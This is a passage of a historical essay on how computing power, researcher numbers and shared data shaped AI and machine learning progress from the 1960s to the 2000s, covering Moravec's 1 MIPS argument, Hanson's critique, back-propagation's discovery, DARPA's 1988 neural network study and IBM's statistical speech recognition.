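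SIGART's growth also does not imply that machine learning grew. The leading AI textbooks of the time taught symbolic methods. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook covered networks that start from random connections in two sentences, on the grounds that "none of them have met with any degree of success". When large sums returned in the 1980s, they went mainly to expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. DARPA based its 1983 Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing expert systems, language programs and vision programs would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. A slump followed at the end of the decade.

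### Thirty years at one MIPS

A field that grows faster than its budget has to spread its computers more thinly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that this was the main reason for slow progress. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI programs ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, although computers in general improved a hundred thousandfold. He used this history to explain why he expected faster progress in the decades to come. His machines and prices, with the 1970s price from *Power and Presence* (1998), an online summary of a chapter in his book *Robot*, were roughly these:

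| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

At these prices, $10 million bought ten computers in the 1970s and would have bought 10,000 in 1990. Laboratories could have had faster computers instead by continuing to buy million-dollar machines, but most could not afford to. After 1990, AI researchers had little room to switch to cheaper machines, so each new generation made their programs faster. By 1998, the programs had about 500 MIPS of computing power.

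Moravec gave two explanations for the long standstill. In *Power and Presence* he wrote that the money available fell as fast as the price of computing. If that were the whole explanation, a thousandfold fall in price would have come with a thousandfold fall in spending, and the field would have ended up with no more machines than it started with. His caption to *The big freeze* (1998), a chart from the book, cites both falling funds and rising numbers of machines, and the caption to a later version, *AI's Sudden Boil*, says that the computer population "increased greatly". The growth of SIGART and the return of government money in the 1980s both favour the second explanation, that the field bought more and more computing but divided it among more and more people.

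The 1 MIPS figure is rounded. In the same article, Moravec says that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s, so a well-equipped group got past 1 MIPS a little before 1990. More importantly, the computing each researcher got also depended on how many people shared the machine. Many people shared a PDP-10, while a Sun-3 typically sat on one researcher's desk. Someone who had used a twentieth of a PDP-10 would have had twenty times as much computing on a Sun-3, although both ran at 1 MIPS.

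Speed mattered to Moravec because a robot has to interpret an image in time to avoid a collision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that when he worked on simple stereo vision in the early 1970s, the PDP-10 was "hugely insufficient" for doing it in real time. Training a network, by contrast, can run overnight or over a holiday, so a slow computer delays the work but doesn't make it impossible.

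Moravec observed that slow computers also favored handcrafted programs over ones that learned. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully handcrafted because the machine had no capacity to waste. At 100 MIPS, programs could weigh many hypotheses with many adjustable numbers, and a learning procedure set those numbers better than an overworked programmer could. Similarly, the good commercial programs for reading printed text that appeared when computers reached 10 MIPS used handmade detectors for parts of letters, and trainable ones came after 100 MIPS. If he is right, researchers of the 1970s who preferred handwritten rules made a sensible choice for the machines they had.

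Many researchers, however, did not feel short of computing power. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and one of AI's founders, argued that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that theory was lacking. He joked that achieving it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec admitted that researchers kept to 1-MIPS machines "partly from habit". A laboratory director who thought existing computers were fast enough was unlikely to spend grant money on a faster one.

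### Chess got the big machines

Moravec's main exception was computer chess. The game attracted so much publicity that IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel gave programmers time on their best machines or built special ones. Some supercomputers played in tournaments during testing, before their makers shipped them to nuclear weapons laboratories. By Moravec's figures, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800, a novice's level, in 1956 to above 2700 in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue had 256 specialized chips and examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of an ordinary computer running at roughly 3 million MIPS.

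He credited the improvement to a handful of good ideas, better libraries of openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. That is about 23 doublings. If this increase had accounted for all of the improvement, each doubling would have been worth about 80 rating points.

Chess programs clearly benefited from faster hardware, but their progress doesn't isolate the effect of computing power. The companies supplied talented engineers along with the machines, so people, money and computing grew together. Chess also has exact rules, and a program can usually play better by looking further ahead, whereas there are no comparable rules or methods for understanding a sentence.

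Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM is closer to machine learning. It ran in the late 1950s on an IBM 704, one of the largest computers of the day, learned its own weights for scoring positions, and beat a Connecticut champion. This suggests that early learning methods could do well with a large computer and a suitable task, though one game against a state champion is weak evidence.

### Hanson's question: fewer researchers with faster computers?

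In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he saw an awkward implication that AI would advance faster if funders dismissed most researchers and gave supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec needed to show how fast that was between 1960 and 1990. Some AI groups had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors.

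Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a supercomputer, and that the few millions spent on it over decades would not have bought a serious one. That sum is hard to believe, because translation alone received $12 million or more, and he described the AI computers of the mid-1960s as $10 million supercomputers. He was more convincing about the Connection Machine, because he had used one. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto a version with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. Robotics laboratories also built their own special computers for vision, but these typically took five years to become usable, and by then an ordinary machine with the same power cost less. Rosen's group at SRI had lost time in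 much the same way in the early 1960s.

On Hanson's proposal, Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would make each of them 100 times more powerful, a lead of about seven years with computing power doubling yearly. He added that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the argument still held after this cut, because a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much. By Moravec's reasoning, that would put them more than three years ahead.

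Moravec then built a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer, including support. In year 1 that buys 100 MIPS, and the power it buys doubles every year. Human-level AI needs a single computer of 10⁸ MIPS, his estimate for the brain. If each researcher has $m$ times the standard computer budget, AI arrives in year $t$ when

$$100 \times m \times 2^{\,t-1} = 10^8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = 1 + \log_2\!\left(\frac{10^6}{m}\right)$$

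With the standard budget, m is 1 and t is 20.9, which Moravec rounds down to year 20. The last column of the table multiplies the number of researchers by the arrival year he gives, to show how much human work each scenario allows.

| Researchers | Computer budget each | Salaries saved per year | AI arrives | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | None | Year 20 | 20,000 |
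| 500 | $200,000 | $50 million | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | $87.5 million | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | $99 million | Year 14 | 140 |

All four scenarios spend $100 million a year on computers. The original 1,000 researchers cost another $100 million in salaries. Moravec describes the second scenario as using the money saved by dismissing researchers to double everyone else's computing, but he doesn't add the savings to the hardware budget in any scenario. If the funders still spent the full $200 million in that scenario, the 500 remaining researchers would cost $50 million, leaving $150 million for hardware. Each would have a $300,000 computer, three times the standard, and AI would arrive at t = 19.3 instead of 19.9, about seven months sooner. Spending the savings would bring AI forward by no more than a year in any scenario, because it would at most double the hardware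 budget, and a doubling saves one year.

The researcher-years matter far more. Moravec's dates hold only if ten people can discover in 14 years what 1,000 would have discovered in 20, with less than a hundredth of the total effort. Moravec did not believe they could. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". The model therefore contradicts a simple reading of his thesis, that computing power alone sets the pace of progress.

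Hanson answered that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers can complete with a given amount of computing. With that formula and an estimate of how many successes AI requires, someone could work out how best to divide the money between researchers and computing. The choice of formula can reverse Moravec's conclusion. His second scenario removes half the people and leaves total computing unchanged. Under Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, that would slow progress by about 43%.

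Hanson also noted that if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once computers were cheap enough. In Moravec's figures, 1,000 researchers cost $4 billion over 20 years. The same sum would pay for 20,000 researchers in year 21 alone, using computers about a million times faster than those of year 1. This plan provides as many researcher-years with much better machines and finishes only about a year later. It wouldn't work, because nobody would have trained the 20,000 researchers and many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. A model that counts only MIPS leaves out these limits on people and time.

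### Short of speed or short of knowledge?

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had all improved as computers got faster. But many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there. They chose problems where they believed the limit was how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge they still had to encode. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much.

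Moravec said the founders of symbolic AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious and would take enormous processing speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge to reproduce. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. Moravec didn't answer directly. He conceded that if someone gave a few researchers vastly more computing overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he maintained that under existing conditions computing power set the pace. This is more modest than his original claim, because it means only that computing was the scarcest input at the time, and data or people could become the scarcest once computing is plentiful.

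Attempts to supply knowledge by hand suggest that a lack of knowledge was a bottleneck for symbolic AI. Doug Lenat, who began the Cyc project in the 1980s to give a program everyday common sense, estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh says that building a single consistent store of such knowledge proved impossible. Expert systems needed far fewer rules, but Digital Equipment still had 59 technical staff maintaining its own in 1989. Another participant in the 1998 commentary, Wlodzislaw Duch, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and that not much had come of it.

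Machine learning blurs the division between speed and knowledge, because a learning program acquires its knowledge by computing on examples. Moravec described Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recognizer from Carnegie Mellon that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings, which thousands of volunteers had supplied in exchange for pizza and ice cream. The system ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. No programmer could have written down everything it learned, and a 1-MIPS machine would probably have been too slow to use that knowledge. A group with only the recordings or only the hardware would have gained little.

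### Training runs grew while machines stood still

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to train well-known systems from 1952 onwards. Before 2010, that number doubled roughly every 20 months. Their detailed estimate is 21.3 months, with a 95% interval from 17.0 to 29.3; for systems that set new records, it is 19.9 months. At 21.3 months, training compute would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990. That growth is surprising if AI computers stayed at 1 MIPS throughout those years, as Moravec says.

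The two claims are compatible because Moravec measured how fast a machine runs, while Sevilla and colleagues counted all the operations in a training run. A slow machine can do a long calculation if it runs for long enough. On their trend line, training a notable system would have needed roughly 700,000 operations in 1960 and 80 billion in 1990. At one operation per instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would finish the 1960 run in under a second and the 1990 run in about 23 hours. Early computers usually needed several instructions for each operation, which would lengthen both times, but a researcher with a private workstation could leave it running for a day or a week. Training the Bell Laboratories digit reader took three days in 1989. Moravec had run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays, and he said that many others had done the same.

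Longer runs became affordable because computing became cheaper. According to Moravec, computing per dollar doubled every two years up to 1980 and every 18 months during the 1980s, so a dollar bought about 100,000 times more computing in 1990 than in 1960. Training compute grew by a similar factor, which implies that a notable training run cost about as much in 1990 as in 1960. The match is partly luck, because the uncertainty in training compute's doubling time allows for growth of anywhere from 5,000-fold to more than two million-fold. Spending per run could therefore have fallen or risen by a factor of about twenty.

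The sample also differs from Moravec's. Sevilla and colleagues picked systems that were widely cited, historically important, or notable for their results or use. This favours people like Samuel, who could use IBM's biggest computer, over the typical researcher with a share of a PDP-10. The sample has only 19 systems for the 58 years before 2010, about one every three years, and the straight line fitted to them cannot show whether growth paused for a decade. They think adding more obscure systems would probably make the estimated doubling time slightly longer, because recent ones are easier to find than old ones.

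Their count also leaves out failed attempts, because papers rarely report them and the data cover only the final training run. Slow computers would have held researchers back most during those attempts. On these figures, a 1-MIPS computer could have repeated a notable training run from 1960 about 5,000 times in an hour, but one from 1990 only once a day. A researcher who wanted to try a hundred designs at the 1990 size would have had to wait more than three months or find more computers.

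## 1980 to 1995: a field of a few dozen people and how its results travelled

The AI interest group SIGART had 3,500 members by 1978, but two years later the leading researchers in machine learning could meet in one room. Jaime Carbonell, Ryszard Michalski and Tom Mitchell organized the first machine learning workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. Tom Dietterich, then a student of Michalski's, told Mitchell that there were "probably thirty people in the room" and probably thirty completely different talks. The organizers chose whom to invite, so thirty is a lower bound on the size of the field.

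### From a workshop to a field

Dietterich remembered the field as chaotic. He had just published what he considered the first attempt to compare several learning algorithms on roughly the same task, and he had worked through the algorithms by hand. Most of the group wanted programs to learn logical rules and believed each problem had one right answer. If a program found a different rule that fitted the training examples equally well, they counted it as a failure. They had no settled practice of testing on separate examples.

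Mitchell and Dietterich both thought the most interesting talk was Ross Quinlan's on ID3, a program that learned decision trees. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of questions, in which each answer determines the next question. The idea reached machine learning through Quinlan, who had learned about such trees as a student of the psychologist Earl Hunt but hadn't thought about them for some fifteen years. While on sabbatical at Stanford, he sat in on a course by Donald Michie, who challenged the class to predict wins in a simple chess endgame. Quinlan remembered Hunt's trees and wrote a program that got about 95% of positions right, and 100% a year later.

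The second workshop was held in June 1983 at the University of Illinois's Allerton House. Jack Mostow (1983), in *Report on Machine Learning Workshop*, counted 33 papers and two panel discussions, one of them on why anyone should bother to model human thinking. He sorted the papers into three groups. Carbonell and others worked on analogy, in which a program adapts the solution of an old problem to a new one. Doug Lenat, John Anderson and Paul Rosenbloom were among those turning general knowledge into faster, more specialized procedures. The largest group of topics was in induction, or drawing general rules from examples, where the researchers included Mitchell, Dietterich and John Holland. Mostow had no heading for neural networks.

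The participants disagreed about what they had in common. Mostow thought the main lesson was that programs should learn gradually, building on what they already knew. Dietterich replied that this was not particularly important, since Quinlan's program coped with errors in its data by training on a whole batch of examples at once. He thought the main theme was a growing concern with what justifies a generalization.

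Selected papers from the 1980 workshop appeared in the book *Machine Learning* in 1983, and a journal of the same name followed in 1986. The International Machine Learning Society's *Previous ICML Conferences* lists the workshops as annual from 1987 and as conferences from 1993. The 2006 meeting drew about 500 researchers from 28 countries, according to the Machine Learning and Inference Laboratory's *R.S. Michalski gives a banquet address*.

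Neural network researchers held their own meetings, which grew much faster. Olazaran reports 60 people at a meeting in Santa Barbara, California, in 1985 and 160 at one in Snowbird, Utah, in 1986. About 2,000 people came to a conference in San Diego in June 1987, and about 750 came to the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) in Denver that November, according to the final report of DARPA's Neural Network Study (1989).

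Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT's business school estimated from 2,740 abstracts that the neural network community grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. They also put its growth at 60%, which does not fit a sixfold rise in two years, whether as a yearly figure or a total. The San Diego meeting alone drew more people than their highest estimate, so much of the audience had probably come to learn about the subject and had not yet published on it. "A few dozen people" fairly describes the founders of the machine learning workshops, but not everyone studying learning programs by the late 1980s.

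### Back-propagation in a network of three units

Much of the excitement was about back-propagation, which solved the problem that had defeated Widrow's group and SRI in the 1960s: how to correct a unit in the middle of the network. Instead of units that switch abruptly, it uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their total input z rises:

$$f(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a network has one input, fixed at 1, which feeds a middle unit H. H feeds two output units, A and B. The weights are 0 from the input to H, −1 from H to A, and 1 from H to B. Both outputs should be 1. H receives 0 and outputs 0.5. A then receives −0.5 and outputs 0.378, while B receives 0.5 and outputs 0.622.

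Each output unit gets an error signal, δ, calculated from its output o and the correct answer t:

$$\delta = o(1-o)(t-o)$$

The last factor is how far the output falls short. The product o(1−o) is the slope of the curve, or how strongly the output responds to a small change in the unit's input. The signals are 0.146 for A and 0.089 for B.

H has no correct answer, but its effect on the outputs follows from the weights: raising H would lower A and raise B. The program therefore sends each output's error signal back along its connection, multiplies it by the weight there, adds the results and multiplies by H's own slope:

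$$\delta_H = 0.5(1-0.5)\left[(-1)(0.146) + (1)(0.089)\right] \approx -0.014$$

A has the larger error, so the sum is negative and H should decrease slightly. Each weight then changes by the error signal of the unit it feeds, times the signal it carries, times a step size, which is 1 here.

| Weight | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to H | 0 | −0.014 × 1 = −0.014 | −0.014 |
| H to A | −1 | 0.146 × 0.5 = +0.073 | −0.927 |
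| H to B | 1 | 0.089 × 0.5 = +0.044 | 1.044 |

With the new weights, A outputs 0.387 and B outputs 0.627, both a little closer to 1. Training repeats this cycle thousands of times over many examples. If the network has more layers, the program passes the error signals back through each one in the same way.

The backward pass takes about as much computing as running the network forward. A researcher who didn't know about backpropagation could find each weight's effect by changing it slightly and running the network again, which takes one extra run per weight. The Bell Laboratories digit reader had 2,578 independent numbers to learn, so its three-day training session would have taken about ten years with this slower method.

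Back-propagation finds the direction in which small changes to the weights reduce the error, so training can stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Critics had long expected this to make any such method fail on hard problems.

### Who found it, and who knew

Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction procedure" in 1962, but he had no effective way to calculate the corrections. Control engineers, who work out how to steer systems such as rockets, had the calculation in some form by the 1960s. LeCun thought the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin could be credited with finding it in the late 1950s, and a 1969 textbook by Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho contained a similar method. Five later discoveries show how scattered the literature was.

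| Discoverer | Where it appeared | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa | Master's thesis in Finnish, Helsinki, 1970; journal article in English, 1976 | Tracing rounding errors in calculations |
| Paul Werbos | Harvard doctoral thesis, 1974 | Forecasting, with an example from political science |
| David Parker | MIT technical report, 1985 | Neural networks |
| Yann LeCun | Conference paper in French, Paris, 1985 | Neural networks |
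| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | *Nature* and a book chapter, 1986 | Neural networks |

Linnainmaa's method could calculate the effect of every weight in a network, but his thesis was about something else, and few neural network researchers would have had reason to read it. The *Nature* paper appeared sixteen years after his thesis.

Werbos did have neural networks in mind. He told Olazaran that his Harvard committee found his early work too complicated and sent him to talk to someone reputable, so in 1970 or 1971 he went to Marvin Minsky. Werbos explained that neurons with smoothly varying outputs would get around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, but Minsky was not interested. In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training networks with several layers. A Harvard scientist told him it was clear and would work but was not enough for a doctorate. The political scientist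 Karl Deutsch then suggested applying the method to models of nationalism, and the committee accepted that.

Werbos had an interest in telling the story this way, and he was guessing that the committee was responding to pressure from hostile colleagues. But Minsky confirmed the central point. When asked about funding, he volunteered that someone had once had the idea, and he recognized Werbos's name when Olazaran supplied it. He said he had not considered the method practical because it converged slowly and would probably get stuck.

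Werbos tried again in 1981, when he presented a paper in New York that proposed using the method in neural networks. He also asked Charles Smith, his director at an MIT research centre, to support a project on it. By Werbos's account, Smith thought the idea could work but that Werbos was the wrong person for it, and then moved to a foundation that helped fund the work of Rumelhart's group. Werbos believed his idea had spread to them by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he hadn't heard of Werbos until well after publishing. He learned of Parker's and LeCun's work only after developing his own version, and Olazaran concludes that the three efforts were independent.

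Hinton does not claim to have invented back-propagation. He told Mitchell that several groups had invented it and that his own group had shown that "it really worked to learn representations". His main demonstration used facts about family relationships. The network received a person and a relation as input and had to output the other person. He had 112 examples and kept eight for testing.

### Could it have caught on in the 1970s?

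Better communication would have made no difference if computers had been too slow to try back-propagation. Papert said the demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", while Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Both men were belittling back-propagation when they said this, Papert by calling it obvious and Minsky by calling it impractical, but their claims can be checked against the training records.

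NETtalk, the largest of the early demonstrations, was a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1986 to pronounce English text. It had 18,320 connections and took about 12 hours on a VAX to process 50,000 training examples, counting repeats. Using Moravec's figure of 1 million instructions per second for the VAX, that works out to about 47 instructions per connection for each example. We can use the same ratio to estimate roughly how long other networks would have taken to train on a PDP-10, the standard AI computer of the 1970s, which was nearly as fast as the VAX.

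| Task | Connections | Training examples, with repeats | Time on a whole PDP-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 5 | 2,232 | Under a second |
| Odd or even number of ones among four inputs | 20 | 45,200 | Under a minute |
| Pronouncing English | 18,320 | 50,000 | About 12 hours |
| Bell Laboratories digit reader | 98,442 | 295,000 | About 16 days |

Papert was right about the small networks. A group with a twentieth of a PDP-10 could even have trained NETtalk in about ten days, if it got the design right the first time. But a single attempt at training a network to read handwriting would have taken two weeks on an entire million-dollar computer.

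Experiments were also the only way to settle whether training would get stuck in local minima. Rumelhart and his colleagues ran many simulations and reported that training reached a solution "in virtually every case". Minsky and Papert objected in 1988 that nobody had proved anything about larger problems, and that methods of this kind had always got worse as problems grew. The objection was reasonable for networks with a few dozen weights, but people could have started testing its prediction fifteen years earlier. Cheaper computing may have made them more willing to run such tests. Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s an efficient method took a few thousand trials, whereas a million was now "not so bad".

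Better connections alone would probably not have changed much in the early 1970s. Werbos explained the idea to one of the best-connected people in AI, without success. He lacked an audience that wanted to train networks with several layers, and the groups that had wanted this most had left the field by 1966.

Better communication would more plausibly have helped in the early 1960s. Widrow's rule for a single unit already changed weights in the direction that reduced the squared error, and control engineers were learning to pass such calculations backwards through many steps. Nobody combined the two with smooth units. Widrow later wrote that the idea "never occurred to neural network researchers" of that decade, largely because they worked almost exclusively with units that switched abruptly. Sejnowski thought that the change to smooth units, though mathematically small, made the difference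 "like night to day".

A larger community might also have discovered the method independently. Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group each did so in the early and mid-1980s, once people were again looking for ways to train several layers. Workstations also became cheaper in those years, so the timing doesn't prove that the number of researchers was decisive. But the small experiments needed so little computing that a few hundred interested people could plausibly have found a method and shown that it worked on small problems by the early 1970s.

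### Programs on paper and results by post

Researchers who did hear of a method usually got a page of equations and had to write the program themselves. That was easy for an exclusive-or network, but larger experiments needed tools that nobody could download. When LeCun joined Hinton's group in Toronto in 1987, he was still completing a neural network simulator, for which he and Léon Bottou had written a Lisp interpreter. He spent so much time programming that Hinton thought he was not doing anything. LeCun then added weight sharing to the simulator, and by about early 1988 he was getting good results on simple shapes and characters that he had drawn with his computer mouse. Without the simulator, he could not have tried the design that he later used on zip codes at Bell Laboratories.

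Other groups were duplicating this work. At least five organizations described their own neural network simulators to DARPA's panels in the winter of 1987–88, including the University of Southern California, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and three companies. DARPA also found that computers with many processors were so hard to program that researchers could make only limited use of them. By its figures, a personal computer handled 25,000 connections a second, a Sun-3 workstation 250,000 and a Cray supercomputer 50 million.

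News also travelled unevenly. Mostow e-mailed a draft of his workshop report in July 1983, three months before it was due in SIGART's printed newsletter. The editor of an electronic mailing list shortened it and told readers they could copy the full version, about 12 printed pages, from a computer at SRI. The workshop papers were available only by post from Illinois, for $27.88 including postage, until the few spare copies ran out. Researchers with a network connection could therefore learn within weeks what people had discussed, but they still had to buy the printed papers to find out how the methods worked.

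Separate communities also duplicated each other's work. While Quinlan was developing ID3, the statisticians Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone were working on a similar method for building decision trees, which they published in a 1984 book. Statisticians had also been publishing since the mid-1970s on how to test a model with data held back from fitting it, a practice that Dietterich says his colleagues had not yet settled on in 1980. He explained that machine learning "was not a field of statistics" and had grown out of attempts to represent knowledge in logic.

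In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant helped bring the two ways of thinking together. He assumed that training examples and later test cases come at random from the same source. This let him calculate how many examples a program needs, given the complexity of the possible rules, the tolerable error rate and the acceptable chance of failure. Researchers who disagreed about methods could now state a learning problem in the same terms.

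Even neural network researchers lost track of one another. Widrow had spent the 1970s on adaptive filters, and he went to the Snowbird meeting in 1986 after hearing that neural networks were back. A speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody recognized him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself, and everyone wanted to hear about the old days. Personal contact could also bring together people who took different approaches to AI. That same spring, Mitchell, Hinton and Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, taught a course together at Carnegie Mellon because all three happened to be there.

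### The DARPA study of 1988

DARPA had largely abandoned neural networks for symbolic AI in the 1960s. In the summer of 1987 it asked for position papers on neural networks and received almost 300. It then commissioned a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988 and whose panels heard about 250 presentations. Widrow directed the study, and many of the panel members worked on neural networks, so the review was not neutral. But the panels also heard from sceptics, including Minsky, and the physicist Richard Feynman asked them what neural networks were good for, how they knew, and what other techniques could do the same job.

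There was little evidence that neural networks were useful. Researchers described 77 applications, but only four were in regular use. One of the four was a single adjustable unit that cleaned up signals on long-distance telephone lines, and another was a single-layer network that monitored a light bulb factory. Neither needed back-propagation. The experiments with multilayer networks still used very small data sets. One network learned to tell undersea rocks from metal cylinders by training on 104 sonar echoes. It classified 90% of another 104 correctly, which was comparable to human operators. A network for recognizing vowels had about 330 recorded sounds for training and testing combined.

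DARPA's panels blamed a lack of money and inadequate computers, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". Their survey supports the complaint about money more than the one about computers. Without funding, most applications ran on cheap personal computers and used far less speed and memory than existing machines could provide. The panels expected even modest funding to close this gap soon. But researchers may have chosen small problems because they knew what their computers could handle, so their low use of computing doesn't show that they had enough of it.

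The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. In November 1988 DARPA announced a commitment of $33 million over 17 months, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. That was about $23 million a year, a little under half the average yearly rate the study had suggested. DARPA wanted to see what neural networks could do better than conventional computers before deciding whether to spend more.

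## 1976 to 2005: what happened where someone paid for shared data

DARPA had been testing rival speech recognizers since 1987, on recordings it had paid for, when it funded neural networks in 1988. Speech and language researchers worked in the same decades as other machine learning researchers and on similar computers, but some had sponsors who bought data and measured results. Those sponsored researchers are the nearest thing to a control group. If a shortage of data slowed machine learning, they should have advanced faster than researchers who had to find their own data.

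### How IBM turned speech into counting

John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter to a journal. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them. Liberman writes in his 2010 obituary, *Fred Jelinek*, that the letter did even more damage than ALPAC's report, and that most US researchers then kept to very small vocabularies or avoided speech recognition. Liberman probably overstates the damage, because ARPA began a six-year speech project in 1971.

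IBM started its own speech recognition project in 1972. Fred Jelinek, an information theorist from Cornell University, came for a summer job and ended up running the group. Jelinek (2009) recalled in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that the company feared computers would soon be fast enough for every customer, and that it expected speech recognition to use a lot of computing.

His group treated recognition as a guess about which words had most probably produced a given sound. The computer cut the recording into hundredths of a second and replaced each slice with one of 200 symbols for typical sounds, so a three-second sentence became a string of 300 symbols, A. It then searched for the word sequence W with the highest product of two probabilities:

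$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The acoustic model gives P(A|W), the probability that someone saying W would produce the sounds A. The language model gives P(W), the probability that anyone would say W. "To", "too" and "two" sound alike, so the acoustic model can't distinguish them, but the language model gives "I went to London" a much higher probability than "I went two London".

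The group built its acoustic model from hidden Markov models, each representing one speech sound. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) describes a version in which a sound has three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. Each state has a probability of producing each symbol and a probability of lasting for another slice, which allows for slow and fast speakers. A program estimates all these probabilities from recordings with known transcripts.

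This takes a lot of speech, because people pronounce a sound differently depending on the sounds around it. IBM modelled each sound together with the sounds before and after it, and about 50 basic sounds make 125,000 such combinations. With three states each and 256 symbols, as in Makhoul and Schwartz's example, a full set of models would need 96 million symbol probabilities. Five hours of speech contain only 1.8 million slices to estimate them from. IBM therefore grouped similar combinations and let each group share a model.

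The language model had the same problem with text. From about 1978, the group worked with a 5,000-word vocabulary and sentences from IBM's internal correspondence. It predicted each word from the two before it, but 5,000 words can form 125 billion three-word sequences, and most of them never appear in any collection of text. Simple counting would give a missing sequence a probability of zero, and the recognizer would make a mistake whenever someone said it. The group's solution was to mix the frequencies of three-word sequences, two-word sequences and single words:

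$$P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) = \lambda_3 f(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) + \lambda_2 f(w_3 \mid w_2) + \lambda_1 f(w_3)$$

Here f is a frequency in the training text, and the weights λ add up to 1. Suppose "prices fell yesterday" never occurs in the text, but "yesterday" follows "fell" 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "yesterday" after "prices fell" is 0 + 0.006 + 0.0001, or about 0.6%. More training text makes such workarounds less necessary.

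By 1984 the system, called Tangora, ran in close to real time. Speakers still had to pause between words, and the group had to train it separately for each speaker.

ARPA's project also had money, but most of its groups relied on handwritten rules and stored sound patterns. Jelinek thought its best recognizer was Dragon, which two Carnegie Mellon students, Jim and Janet Baker, had built with hidden Markov models. He was not neutral, since he used the same method and later hired them both. But if he was right, the choice of method mattered even among groups with the same sponsor.

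### The common task method

Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986, when the agency still had to reassure sceptics who shared Pierce's view. He had every group work on the same problem, an arrangement known as the common task method. DARPA paid for transcribed recordings, and all the groups trained their systems on the same portion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests on other recordings. Each group submitted its system's output in a standard format, NIST scored them all by the same rules, and everyone saw the results.

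The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the price rose sharply today" and the program writes "the prize rose today", one word is wrong and one is missing out of five, so the error rate is 40%.

The first tests were small. Texas Instruments recorded sentences for a benchmark test before a DARPA meeting in March 1987, according to reports that the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes. In a preliminary trial, the contractor BBN used 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers. The sentences were queries to a naval database, such as a request to list all cruisers.

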